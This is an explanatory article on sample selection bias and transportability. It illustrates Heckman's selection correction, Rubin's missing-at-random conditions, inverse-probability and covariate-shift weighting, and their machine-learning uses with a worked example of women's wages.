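# Sample selection bias, external validity and transportability: when a result from one population holds in another

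## A sample that differs from the population of interest

Most empirical research measures some units in order to learn about others. A unit is one row in the data, such as a patient, a school or a firm. A drug trial enrols a few thousand patients, and doctors then prescribe the drug to people who were not in the trial. A wage survey collects pay from people with jobs, and a ministry uses it to estimate what people without jobs could earn. Econometricians discuss the risk of generalizing in this way as sample selection bias, methodologists of research design as external validity, and researchers in causal inference as transportability. The three terms differ somewhat in meaning, but they all raise the question of what justifies applying a conclusion about the units studied to other units.

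Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019) write in *Generalizability in Causal Inference* that "inference is always from something to something." Textbook statistics covers inference from a random sample to the population it was drawn from. Researchers may also want to generalize from a selected study to the population at large, or from several populations to a new one. Each of these inferences requires its own assumptions. The usual formula for a margin of error does not account for people who had no chance of entering the sample.

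The sample is the set of units actually studied, and the target population is the set about which someone wants a conclusion. A doctor's target might be every patient who could walk into the clinic. The trials behind the doctor's decisions may have a very different make-up: cancer trials enrol too few African Americans, who face a higher risk of many cancers, as Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, point out. A covariate, written x, is a recorded characteristic of a unit, such as age or schooling. The selection indicator S equals 1 if the researcher observes a unit's outcome and 0 if not. (Notation varies across the literature. Charles Manski, an econometrician, writes z for this indicator, and some statisticians use S for the treatment a unit received.)

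### A thousand women, six hundred wages

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, half have little schooling and half have more. A researcher knows everyone's schooling but sees an hourly wage only for the women who work.

| Schooling | Women | Working (S = 1) | Mean hourly wage of those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 500 | 200 | 14 |
| More | 500 | 400 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 20 |

The researcher wants to know what the mean wage would be if all 1,000 women worked. The 60% who do work earn 20 on average. If the other 400 would earn m on average, the mean for everyone would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × m, or 12 + 0.4m. The researcher cannot compute m, because the data contain no wages for those 400 women.

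Answering "20" assumes that m is also 20. The table gives a reason to doubt this, since two thirds of the workers have more schooling, compared with half of all the women. If schooling were the only relevant difference between workers and the rest, the 300 non-workers with little schooling would average 14 and the 100 with more would average 23. Then m would be 16.25 and the overall mean 18.5, so the workers' mean would be 1.5 too high, only because their mix of schooling is different. This is selection on covariates, which means that entry into the sample depends only on things the researcher has recorded. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting mismatch covariate shift.

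Even women with the same schooling don't take jobs at random. In standard labour economics, a woman works if the market offers her more than her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept, so whether an offer is recorded depends partly on its size. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), published when the two economists won the Nobel prize, explains that unrecorded traits that raise a woman's pay presumably also make her more likely to work, so working women don't represent the population. Suppose non-workers with little schooling would earn 10 and those with more would earn 18. Then m is 12 and the overall mean is 16.8, well below the schooling-adjusted 18.5.

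The error could also run in the other direction. If many of the women at home live in wealthy households and would earn high pay, the non-workers might average 17 and 26, which gives an overall mean of 19.7. This is selection on unrecorded factors, and the same table is consistent with 16.8, 18.5 and 19.7.

How people are selected into a sample can matter more than how many are left out. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, compare two ways of restricting a survey sample. In the first, a researcher estimates how much schooling raises income but has data only on people with incomes below $15,000, as in some US income-support experiments of the 1970s. Well-educated people then appear in the data only if they earn unusually little for their education, so the researcher underestimates the effect of schooling. In the second, the researcher drops everyone with a lot of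 schooling. This may discard as many people, yet the estimate for those who remain is unbiased, provided that each extra year of schooling adds the same amount to income throughout. The results differ because the income ceiling selects on the outcome, and therefore on every unrecorded factor that affects income, while the schooling cut-off selects on a covariate.

A sample can even hide a strong relationship. Studies of students within particular colleges found that scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, did little to predict who would graduate. But some test-takers never apply to these colleges, the colleges reject others, and the rest choose among the colleges that accepted them, all partly for reasons that the analyst can't see. Winship and Mare report that when Manski and the economist David Wise analysed attendance and graduation together, they found that SAT scores strongly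 predicted graduation.

A program that predicts pay can have the same problem. Trained on the 600 workers, it will correctly learn that workers with little schooling average 14 an hour and workers with more average 23. Suppose it is then used to advise the 400 non-workers on whether a job is worth taking. If the two groups differ only in schooling, its predictions will be right on average. If non-workers would really earn 10 and 18, it will overstate their pay by 4 or 5 an hour. Testing it on held-out workers would not reveal the error, because they were selected in the same way as the workers it was trained on.

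### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose the researcher surveys a million women instead of a thousand, the same proportion work, and wages have a standard deviation of 6. With 600 workers, a 95% confidence interval for the workers' mean wage runs from about 19.5 to 20.5. With 600,000, it runs from about 19.98 to 20.02. The bigger survey gives a much better estimate of the mean wage of working women. As an estimate of what all the women would earn, the workers' mean is just as biased as before, but the narrower interval makes it look more trustworthy.

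A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Estimation, which comes after identification, means getting close to the quantity with limited data. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, calls identification the core problem of those sciences. He argues that larger samples sharpen the conclusions researchers can already draw, but that new kinds of conclusion require new knowledge of the population or a different way of sampling it. In the wage example, more payslips would not solve the problem. The schooling records of the 400 non-workers let researchers correct the sample's mix of schooling, but this helps only if schooling accounts for all the relevant difference between workers and non-workers. An experiment that got some of the non-workers into jobs would reveal something about m.

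The researcher cannot use these data to test whether, at each level of schooling, non-workers would earn what workers do. Manski shows that nobody can reject this hypothesis, because the missing wages could always have the same distribution as the observed ones. Nobody can confirm it from the data either, so support has to come from elsewhere, for instance from knowledge of why these women are not working.

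Manski distinguishes this problem from a cruder one, which he calls extrapolation. Suppose no woman with little schooling worked at all. The researcher would have no wages for that group and would have to assume some rule linking pay to schooling, such as a straight line. Researchers can detect a bad rule within the range their data cover. Outside that range, two rules may fit every observation equally well and still predict very different wages, and only data collected there can settle the disagreement. The problem with the women in the table is milder. Some wages are available at both levels of schooling, but the workers who earn them may not be typical.

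### Effects and causal diagrams

So far the target has been an average wage, but people often want to know what an intervention would do. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. The treatment effect is the difference between them, usually averaged over a population. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. If a fourth-grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, the test score she would have had on the standard one is missing, much as a non-worker's wage is missing. Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, using some units to learn about one potential outcome and other units to learn about the other.

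Random assignment makes that comparison fair among the units in the study, but it does not make them resemble anyone else. Suppose a training course raises pay by 1 an hour for women with little schooling and by 4 an hour for women with more. A perfectly run randomized trial among the 600 workers would find an average effect of 3, which is correct for those workers, but the average effect among all 1,000 women would be 2.5. Methodologists say that the trial has internal validity, because the treatment did cause the difference seen, but that its external validity is in doubt.

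If the course had raised everyone's pay by 3, the unusual mix of workers would not have mattered. Degtiar and Rose, following earlier work, say that differences between people bias the average effect only if the chance of entering the study varies, the effect varies, and the two are correlated. A sample that gives a poor estimate of wage levels can therefore still give a good estimate of a course's effect. These conditions cover only differences between people. A study and its target may also differ in setting, in how staff deliver the treatment and in how researchers measure the outcome, and Degtiar and Rose note that most statistical methods assume these differences away.

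Biostatisticians often speak of generalizability if the study sample is part of the target population and of transportability if it lies at least partly outside. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) still follows this usage. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on causal inference, use a more formal definition, in which a causal effect found in one population is transportable to another if it can be computed for the second population from the available data and a stated causal diagram.

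A causal diagram is a drawing in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. It has no numbers and no equations. For the women, the simple story is

schooling → wage, schooling → works

and the troublesome one adds an unrecorded trait, say drive:

drive → wage, drive → works

The strong claims in a causal diagram are about the arrows it leaves out. As Cinelli and Bareinboim explain, a diagram encodes which variables have no direct effect on each other and which have no unobserved common cause. Leaving out drive is a claim that nothing unrecorded affects both work and pay. We can't tell from the wage table which of the two diagrams is right, so choosing between them requires knowledge about these women.

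### From the 1950s to 2014

Economists studied parts of the selection problem in the 1950s, when A. D. Roy described how people sort themselves into occupations (1951) and James Tobin analyzed outcomes that cluster at a limit (1958). But according to Manski, econometricians began studying selection in a sustained way only in the early 1970s. Until then, they had generally assumed it was harmless. Research design already had its own tradition, shaped by the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1963 book with Julian Stanley. Campbell held that a study should first get the causal answer right for the people in it, and that whether the answer holds for other people comes second.

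In 1974 Reuben Gronau, H. Gregg Lewis and James Heckman each published work on wages, which researchers see only for people who choose to work. Heckman's solution, best known from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979), is to model the decision that puts people into the sample and use that model to correct the estimate. The statistician Donald Rubin, whose work on potential outcomes also dates from the 1970s, asked when researchers can safely leave the selection process unmodelled. His answer is that they can if the recorded data account for everything that links selection to the missing outcomes.

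Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, disputed Campbell's ordering in 1982, arguing that an evaluation should start from the people and settings where its results will be used. From 1989, Manski developed an approach that first works out the range of answers the data allow with no assumption about the missing outcomes, and then how much each added assumption narrows that range. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, have the researcher mark on a causal diagram where two populations may differ, and then derive whether an effect found in one can be calculated for the other.

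Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed the seventh position mostly after 2014. They collect data from several environments, each with its own distribution, and look for predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them, hoping it will also hold in a new environment.

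## Heckman's approach of modelling how the sample was selected

Adjusting for schooling gives an estimated mean wage of 18.5 for all 1,000 women, which is right only if no unrecorded factor affects both work and pay. Heckman's approach allows for such factors and tries to measure their effect. The researcher writes one equation for wages and another for the decision to work, then estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two. The non-workers' wages are missing, but their decision not to work gives some information about what they would have earned.

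### Wages that people turned down

The idea that people sort themselves goes back to Roy, whose 1951 paper on the distribution of earnings described a village where each person could hunt rabbits or fish for trout. If people choose whichever pays them better, the earnings of fishermen show what fishing pays those who chose it, but not what the hunters would earn if they fished. *Structural Models of Selection and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents Heckman's selection model as a special case of a generalized version of Roy's, in which researchers never observe one of the two outcomes.

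In 1974 Gronau applied the idea to women's wages. Surveys record only the wage offers that women accept, and Gronau found that this significantly biased wage comparisons. Lewis commented on the paper in the same journal that year, and Heckman credited Gronau and Lewis with the simple estimator that most people now name after Heckman.

Heckman's 1974 paper added hours of work. In his model, the number of hours a woman works is proportional to the gap between her market wage and her reservation wage, as long as that gap is positive. A single set of parameters therefore governs whether she works, for how long and at what pay. He estimated them together by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

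These models changed how economists interpret wage regressions on working women. If young children keep some women at home but don't affect the pay that employers offer, mothers with jobs may still earn less than other working women because of which mothers take jobs. Heckman pointed out that such a gap is not necessarily evidence that employers discriminate against mothers or that mothers have less experience.

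### From two equations to one missing variable

The model has an outcome equation and a selection equation:

wage = xβ + u

S = 1 if zγ + v > 0, otherwise S = 0

Here x holds the covariates that affect pay, z holds those that affect the decision to work, and β and γ are their coefficients. The errors u and v are the effects of everything unrecorded on pay and work respectively. The researcher sees the wage only if S = 1. Only the sign of zγ + v matters, so its scale is arbitrary, and by convention v has a standard deviation of 1.

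If u and v are unrelated, selection depends only on covariates, and including those covariates in the wage regression deals with it. Heckman's case is the one in which they are related, for instance because drive raises both. He assumed that u and v are jointly normal, which implies that the average of u rises or falls in a straight line with v:

E[u | v] = σv

where σ is the covariance of the two errors.

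A woman works if v is greater than −zγ, so the women with jobs are those with the higher values of v. For a standard normal variable, the average of the values above −zγ is

λ = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of zγ, which is also the probability that the woman works. This ratio is the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero if almost everyone with a given z works, and it grows without limit as the probability of working falls towards zero. Intuitively, if few women of some type take jobs, the few who do must have unusually strong unrecorded reasons.

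Putting the pieces together, the average wage among workers with given covariates is

E[wage | x, z, S = 1] = xβ + σλ

An ordinary regression on the workers leaves out the last term. Heckman's insight was that this is the familiar problem of an omitted variable, and that the researcher can calculate the variable. The two-step estimator does so as follows:

1. Using everyone, workers and non-workers, fit a probit model of the decision to work. (A probit turns a weighted sum of covariates into a probability by means of the normal curve.) Use the fitted weights to compute λ for each worker.
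2. Using the workers only, regress wages on x and λ. The coefficient on λ is an estimate of σ, and the other coefficients are estimates of β with the selection effect removed.

Step 1 requires covariates for the people whose outcomes are missing. Econometricians call a sample that includes this information censored. If the researcher knows nothing about the missing people, the sample is truncated, and λ has to be estimated from another source. The two-step estimator requires a weaker assumption than joint normality. Winship and Mare note that it is enough for v to be normal and for the average of u given v to be linear in v, whereas maximum likelihood relies on the whole joint distribution.

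### The thousand women again

In the wage table, 40% of women with little schooling work, and 80% of those with more schooling do. For an employment rate of 0.4, the height of the normal curve at the cut-off is 0.386, so λ is 0.386 / 0.4, or about 0.97. For a rate of 0.8, λ is 0.280 / 0.8, or about 0.35. Suppose the covariance σ is 2.

| Schooling | Employment rate | λ | Workers' mean wage | Correction (2 × λ) | Corrected mean, all women |
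|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.4 | 0.97 | 14 | 1.9 | 12.1 |
| More | 0.8 | 0.35 | 23 | 0.7 | 22.3 |

Because the two groups are the same size, the overall mean is about 17.2, compared with 20 for the workers and 18.5 after adjustment for schooling. The correction is larger for women with little schooling because fewer of them work, so those who do are less typical.

The model also implies that women with little schooling who stay at home would earn about 10.8 on average if they worked, and those with more schooling about 19.5. A program that advises non-workers on pay should use these lower figures, since a woman's decision to stay at home is evidence about the wage she could get.

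### What Heckman found in the survey data

Heckman tried the method on the National Longitudinal Survey of American women aged 30 to 44, interviewed in 1967. He kept white married women living with their husbands and dropped records with missing information, which left 2,253 of the original 5,083 women. Of these, 701 had worked that year. The probit results were sensible: women with young children or more family assets were less likely to work, and women with more experience or schooling were more likely to.

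For wages, the correction made little difference. Without it, an extra year of work experience was associated with about 1.5% higher hourly pay, and an extra year of schooling with about 7%. With it, the estimate for experience rose to about 2% and the estimate for schooling hardly changed. The coefficient on λ was about 0.10, with a t-statistic of 1.52, so Heckman could not reject the hypothesis that selection was unimportant for wages, whereas Gronau had found that it was important.

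The results for hours were worse. Selection clearly mattered, but the coefficient on λ was negative, whereas the model required it to be positive. The estimates also implied that a woman would work fewer hours as her market wage rose further above her reservation wage, which contradicts the model's premise. Heckman called the negative coefficient "disturbing" and developed a more general model, in which fixed costs of working, in time, money and child care, weaken the link between taking a job and choosing hours.

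In its first application, the method made a small correction where the model seemed to fit and revealed a bad model elsewhere. The second result is arguably more useful, because a researcher who ignored the non-workers would have had no such warning. Heckman's 1974 paper had overstated the effect of work experience on women's wages because the survey's producers had miscoded experience. The two-step estimates cost $15 of computing, against $700 for maximum likelihood, which gave very similar results for wages. Heckman published a version of the method with an application to labour supply as a book chapter in 1980.

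### A variable that affects only the decision

The worked example assumed a covariance of 2. The researcher can't estimate the covariance from the table, which has only two average wages, 14 and 23, for three unknowns: the two corrected means and the covariance. The three overall means shown earlier to be consistent with the table, 18.5, 16.8 and 19.7, correspond to covariances of zero, about 2.6 and about −1.8.

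Researchers get around this with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects whether a unit enters the sample but does not affect its outcome. The usual choice is whether a woman has young children. Suppose that half of the 500 women with little schooling have young children, and that 20% of these mothers work, compared with 60% of the others. Suppose also that the working mothers average 15.2 an hour and the other workers 13.6, which is consistent with the original 200 workers and their mean of 14. If children have no effect on the wages that employers offer, the gap of 1.6 must come from selection, because mothers stay at home unless the offer is unusually good. λ is 1.40 for the mothers and 0.64 for the others. Dividing 1.6 by the difference of 0.76 gives a covariance of about 2.1, and the corrected mean for the whole group is about 12.2.

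The correction depends on the assumption that children have no effect on wage offers. If employers pay mothers less because of career interruptions, the gap of 1.6 understates selection and the correction will be too weak. This restriction is an assumption about how employers set pay, and the survey data can't be used to confirm it. Heckman relied on three such assumptions in his own application, where he left children, family assets and the husband's wage out of the wage equation.

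If no variable qualifies, the formula still produces an answer, because λ is a curved function of the covariates while xβ is a straight line, and the curvature distinguishes the two. But λ is close to a straight line for zγ between −1 and 1, so the regression can barely separate the effect of selection from the effect of schooling. As zγ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, which corresponds to employment rates of 16%, 50% and 84%, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.80 to 0.29. Winship and Mare say that researchers can seldom justify the particular curve on substantive grounds, and that successful use of the method therefore usually requires at least one excluded variable. Even then, λ and the covariates may be so closely correlated that the estimates are imprecise. Precision improves if the selection equation predicts well who works, because λ then varies more.

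Conclusions can depend on which variables are included in the selection equation. Applied to married American women between 1975 and 2001, the correction suggests that selection into work went from negative to positive, meaning that women with jobs at first had lower earning power than otherwise similar women at home, and later had higher earning power. If so, part of the apparent narrowing of the gender pay gap came from a change in which women were working. Critics objected that the selection equation left out the husband's income, which affects whether a wife takes a job and is correlated with the other variables in the equation. If it belongs there, leaving it out makes the wage estimates inconsistent, meaning they would stay wrong however large the sample.

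### Objections to the two-step method

Some objections are undisputed but concern only how the standard errors are calculated, and do not affect the logic of the method. The regression in step 2 treats λ as if the researcher had measured it, but λ is an estimate from step 1. The errors in step 2 are also correlated and vary in size from one worker to another. Running step 2 as an ordinary regression therefore gives the wrong standard errors. William Greene discussed these standard errors in a 1981 comment on Heckman in *Econometrica*, and modern software uses formulas that correct them.

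The normality assumption is a more serious problem. The statistician Roderick Little pointed out in *A Note about Models for Selectivity Bias* (1985) that the method depends heavily on it when both equations contain the same covariates. The example with young children shows that it matters even with an exclusion restriction. With the same employment rates and wages, but a skewed distribution for v, the corrected mean for women with little schooling changes. It is 12.9 if v has a long upper tail (an exponential distribution) and 10.1 if the long tail is at the lower end, compared with 12.2 under normality. With only two employment rates, the researcher cannot tell which of the three distributions is right.

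The severity of this problem depends on how many people are missing. Winship and Mare review work on the simpler problem of estimating a mean when the researcher wrongly assumes normal errors. The bias is minimal if 75% of the sample is complete. At 50% it is substantial in truncated samples but not in censored ones, and below 50% it is substantial in almost all cases. Assuming normality can even give a worse estimate than the plain average of the observed cases. By this standard, the estimate is fairly safe for the women with more schooling, 80% of whom are employed, but not for the other group, where 40% are.

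Patrick Puhani's *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000), a review of simulation studies, finds that the main worry is collinearity, where λ is nearly a linear combination of the covariates. He recommends checking for it before choosing an estimator. If there is none, he prefers maximum likelihood, though the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If there is, ordinary regression on the selected sample is the most robust of the simple options. Although that regression has the bias Heckman's method was designed to correct, a biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one that varies widely from sample to sample. Winship and Mare report that in samples as small as 50, the correction may not reduce the average squared error at all.

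The statistician John Tukey debated the use of such models with Heckman and his co-author Richard Robb in *Drawing Inferences from Self-Selected Samples*, a volume that Howard Wainer edited in 1986. Heckman and Robb's work from this period compared several assumptions that could each solve the selection problem, rather than relying on the normal distribution. Some of these assumptions use repeated observations of the same people. If the unrecorded trait that affects selection stays constant over time, as motivation might, a researcher can remove its effect by subtracting each person's average from her yearly figures. This replaces an assumption about the shape of a distribution with one about stability, which is easier to argue about. The method doesn't help with women who never work, since they have no yearly wages to compare.

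Other econometricians kept the two equations but dropped the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. In James Powell's version, the researcher compares pairs of workers who had about the same probability of being in the sample. The selection term is about the same for both, so it cancels when one wage is subtracted from the other, and the researcher can estimate how pay varies with the covariates without knowing the shape of λ. But the subtraction also removes the intercept, the general level of wages, and Winship and Mare note that this approach cannot recover it. That may not matter to someone estimating the return to schooling, but it matters a great deal for the question about the 1,000 women, because the answer is a wage level.

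Several researchers tried these methods on the same model of married women's hours of work. Methods that relaxed normality in only one of the two equations gave results similar to Heckman's, with slightly larger standard errors. Relaxing it in both changed some coefficients markedly and made the standard errors so large that the data were consistent with a very wide range of results. Heckman's estimates may have been roughly right, or much of their precision may have come from the assumption of normality and not from the data. We can't tell which from this comparison. Winship and Mare recommend that researchers state their assumptions and present results from several methods, including Manski's bounds.

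### Selection equations in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have reused the selection equation where an earlier choice determined the training data, as with search engines. Users click only on results they see, so a relevant page that the engine ranked too low gets no clicks and looks irrelevant in the logs. Ovaisi and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, first model whether the engine showed an item, then add the correction term to the model that predicts clicks. This is Heckman's two-step estimator applied to pages and clicks instead of women and wages. An advantage over the labour-market version is that engineers may know how the ranking system selected the items.

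Kahng, Do and Zhong (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-type Selection Models*, apply Heckman's approach to domain generalization, which means training a model on data from several sources, or domains, so that it works on a source it has never seen, such as a new hospital. They treat each domain as a non-random sample from one common population, where the chance of being sampled depends on both the features and the outcome. Their method learns a selection model for each domain and an outcome model that all domains share, then uses the shared model to make predictions in new domains. They prove that under certain conditions this gives a lower expected error on the population than ordinary training does.

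The assumption that hospitals share an outcome model serves much the same purpose as the exclusion restriction does for wages. Which hospital a patient attends may affect whether she appears in the data, but it must not change how her features relate to her outcome in the underlying population. If hospitals differ in their treatments, or in how they record a diagnosis, that assumption fails and the selection model will wrongly attribute those differences to sampling. The practical versions of the method also assume a particular form for the errors, as Heckman's did.

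## Rubin's ignorability and the reweighting of unrepresentative data

Heckman's method requires a model of how people enter the sample. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions under which a researcher can do without one. He treated the question as one about missing data. In the wage study, wages are missing for 400 of the 1,000 women. If Rubin's conditions hold, the researcher can ignore why those wages are missing, and the study needs neither a selection equation nor an exclusion restriction.

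### Missing at random and not at random

Write y_obs for the recorded values, y_mis for the values behind the blanks and M for the pattern of blanks. The pattern comes from some process with its own parameter ψ. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of process:

- Missing completely at random: p(M | y_obs, y_mis, ψ) = p(M | ψ)
- Missing at random: p(M | y_obs, y_mis, ψ) = p(M | y_obs, ψ)
- Missing not at random: p(M | y_obs, y_mis, ψ) varies with y_mis even if y_obs stays the same

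In the table, 40% of women with little schooling work and 80% of the others do, so wages are not missing completely at random. If they were, work would be unrelated to schooling or pay, and the workers' mean of 20 would be a fair estimate for everyone. The schooling-adjusted mean of 18.5 rests on the assumption that wages are "missing at random", which allows work to depend on schooling because schooling is recorded. In the cases that gave 16.8 and 19.7, unrecorded factors affected both work and pay, so wages are missing not at random.

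### Conditions for ignoring the process

Let θ be what the researcher wants to know, such as the mean wage at each level of schooling. The probability of everything the researcher sees, including which wages are blank, is

p(y_obs, M | θ, ψ) = ∫ p(y_obs, y_mis | θ) p(M | y_obs, y_mis, ψ) dy_mis

The integral runs over all the values that the missing wages could have. If the wages are missing at random, the second factor does not depend on y_mis, so it moves outside the integral and leaves

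p(M | y_obs, ψ) × p(y_obs | θ)

Only the second part contains θ, so the same θ makes the data most probable whether or not the researcher models the blanks. Rubin also required ψ to be distinct from θ, meaning roughly that knowing one would give the researcher no information about the other. If they are not distinct, a researcher who ignores the process loses information.

These two conditions are enough for Bayesian inference and for inference directly from the likelihood. Textbook standard errors require more, because they describe how an estimate would vary if someone repeated the survey many times, and the pattern of blanks could vary as well. For this kind of inference Rubin also required the data to be "observed at random", meaning that the pattern does not depend on the recorded values either. The wage data do not meet this condition. *Missing Data Assumptions*, a 2021 review, argues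 formally for a weaker condition in maximum likelihood, provided that the researcher calculates precision from the curvature of the likelihood at the data actually obtained.

Rubin's conditions are the weakest that guarantee a correct answer in general. A researcher who violates them may still get the right answer by luck, for instance if the women at home include as many potential high earners as low earners. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that statisticians had used the central condition, "missing at random", inconsistently. Some apply it only to the pattern of missing values that occurred, and others to every pattern that could have occurred.

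### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Survey statisticians already had a way to reweight unrepresentative data. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson considered surveys in which units have different chances of inclusion, and proposed dividing each recorded value by that unit's chance. A woman with a 40% chance of inclusion counts 2.5 times. Over many surveys she would be included 40% of the time and contribute 2.5 times her wage each time, so her average contribution would equal her wage.

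For the 600 workers, the calculation is

(200 × 2.5 × 14 + 400 × 1.25 × 23) / 1,000 = 18.5

This matches the earlier result from filling in each group's average.

Survey designers know these probabilities because they choose them. Here the researcher has to estimate the 40% and the 80% from the schooling records and assume that nothing else links work to pay. With dozens of covariates, most combinations would contain too few women for simple percentages, so the researcher fits a model of the probability. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin studied the equivalent number for treatments, a unit's probability of receiving the treatment given its covariates, and called it the propensity score. They proved that if adjusting for the covariates makes treated and untreated units comparable, adjusting for the score alone does too. Researchers use similar weights to extend trial results to a wider population.

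Unlike Heckman's correction, these weights adjust only the mix of schooling, so they give 18.5 whatever the women at home are like.

### Covariate shift as the same assumption

Machine-learning researchers know Rubin's condition under a different name. Let p* be the distribution in the target population and p the distribution in the sample, so that p(y | x) is short for p*(y | x, S = 1). By Bayes' rule,

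p*(y | x, S = 1) = p*(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

If outcomes are missing at random given x, the two probabilities of selection are equal and cancel, leaving p(y | x) = p*(y | x). This is the definition of covariate shift, in which the mix of covariates changes but the relation of outcome to covariates does not. The converse also holds, so missingness at random and covariate shift are equivalent for a sample selected from the target.

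The weights follow in two lines. Take any quantity h(x, y), such as a wage or the error of a prediction. Its average in the target is

E*[h] = ∫∫ h(x, y) p*(y | x) p*(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ h(x, y) [p*(x) / p(x)] p(y | x) p(x) dy dx

The second line is an average over the sample, with each unit weighted by p*(x)/p(x). In the example, women with little schooling make up half of the target and a third of the sample, so their weight is 1.5. The others get 0.75. These are the Horvitz–Thompson weights times the overall employment rate of 0.6, and they give 18.5 again. The formula fails if the target includes a kind of person who never enters the sample, because p(x) is zero for them.

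### Shimodaira and the wrong model

The term covariate shift comes from the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Liu, Tang and colleagues adopt his definition with little change in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025). In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira considered fitting a model by maximum likelihood to data whose covariates are distributed differently from the population's. He proved that if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, the best weights in large samples are p*(x)/p(x), the covariate density in the population divided by that in the data. If the model is correct, leaving the data unweighted is best.

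One of his examples shows the difference. The true relation is y = −x + x³ plus noise. The training values of x have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A straight line fitted to unlimited training data has a slope of 0.5, while the best straight line for the target has a slope of −0.73. The unweighted line therefore gives the wrong direction of the relation for most of the target, and weights would fix this. If the researcher fitted a cubic curve instead, both sets of data would lead to the same curve, so weights would be unnecessary.

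If the model is correct, the true parameters give the best fit at every value of x, so they also give the best fit for any mixture of values, including the unrepresentative one in the sample. Tian (2024) proves this in a few lines in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. In that case the weights only add variance, because they make the estimate depend more heavily on a few observations.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result: for a large set of problems in which the model is correct, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if it also uses data from the target. When the model is wrong, weighted likelihood is optimal in certain worst-case settings, provided the weights are bounded. The choice between the two therefore depends on how far one trusts the model. *When is Importance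 Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that misspecification occurs in practice. A straight line relating pay to schooling, for example, is rarely exactly right.

Shimodaira's references lean towards model selection and the theory of misspecified models. The MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, lists 21 of them and gives titles for 14. Of those 14, one is about unequal selection probabilities in surveys and another is about incomplete data, but none is by Rubin or Heckman.

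### Zadrozny, Huang and the training of classifiers

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, approaches the problem through Heckman's work and Little and Rubin's missing-data textbook, and does not cite Shimodaira. She matches cases of selection to the statisticians' three classes of missing data, and argues that classifier learning mostly needs the missing-at-random case, whereas econometricians usually assume the harder one. The goals differ, since an economist who wants the effect of schooling on pay must keep some variables out of the wage equation, while someone who only wants good predictions can add every variable that affected selection.

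Zadrozny then asked which learning methods selection bias would harm. She called a method local if, with enough data, its output depends only on p(y | x), and global if it also depends on p(x). Logistic regression was local, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, was global. She tested this on a census dataset called Adult by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. As the training set grew, the harm to logistic regression shrank, while the error of naive Bayes rose. Decision trees, which she had classed as global, performed surprisingly well despite the selection.

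Her argument about logistic regression holds only if the logistic model is correct. If it isn't, the fitted curve depends on where the data are, as Shimodaira's straight line did.

Zadrozny's most useful point is that even a method that learns the right rule from a selected sample will get a misleading score on a selected test set, because the score is an average over all the cases. She therefore considered it more important to correct the evaluation than the training. Her example used charity donors whose mean gift was 15.62. She gave those with lower incomes a 0.3 chance of selection and the rest a 0.9 chance. The plain average for the selected donors was consistently too high. Over 1,000 repetitions, the weighted averages centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more than the plain ones.

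Zadrozny's method requires the selection probabilities, or a way to estimate them. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006), which cites Heckman, Shimodaira and Zadrozny but not Rubin, introduces kernel mean matching, which does not need them. The method uses covariates from the target, but no outcomes, and weights the training cases so that their average matches the target's in a space of features rich enough to capture the whole distribution. For the women, the only feature is having more schooling, which 67% of the sample and 50% of the target have. Women with more schooling therefore get a weight of 0.75, and the others get 1.5.

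Huang and colleagues deliberately biased the selection of training cases in 23 tests on benchmark data. Their method was the most accurate of three in 13 of the tests. They report that it always improved on unweighted training and sometimes beat weights from the true selection probabilities. It also helped when selection depended on the outcome, although it assumes otherwise. They found no improvement on the smaller datasets, because weights reduce the effective number of cases.

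We shouldn't conclude too much from the successes with selection on the outcome. In breast cancer screening, one of the paper's motivating examples, the women who attend tend to have been screened recently and so have a lower risk of cancer. Matching on age would not correct for that without a record of the earlier screening.

### The cost of large weights

A common measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 600 workers it is about 533, so the loss is small. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 500 women with little schooling had jobs. Each would get a weight of 20.5, so those ten would carry half the total weight, and the 410 recorded wages would give an estimate about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted wages.

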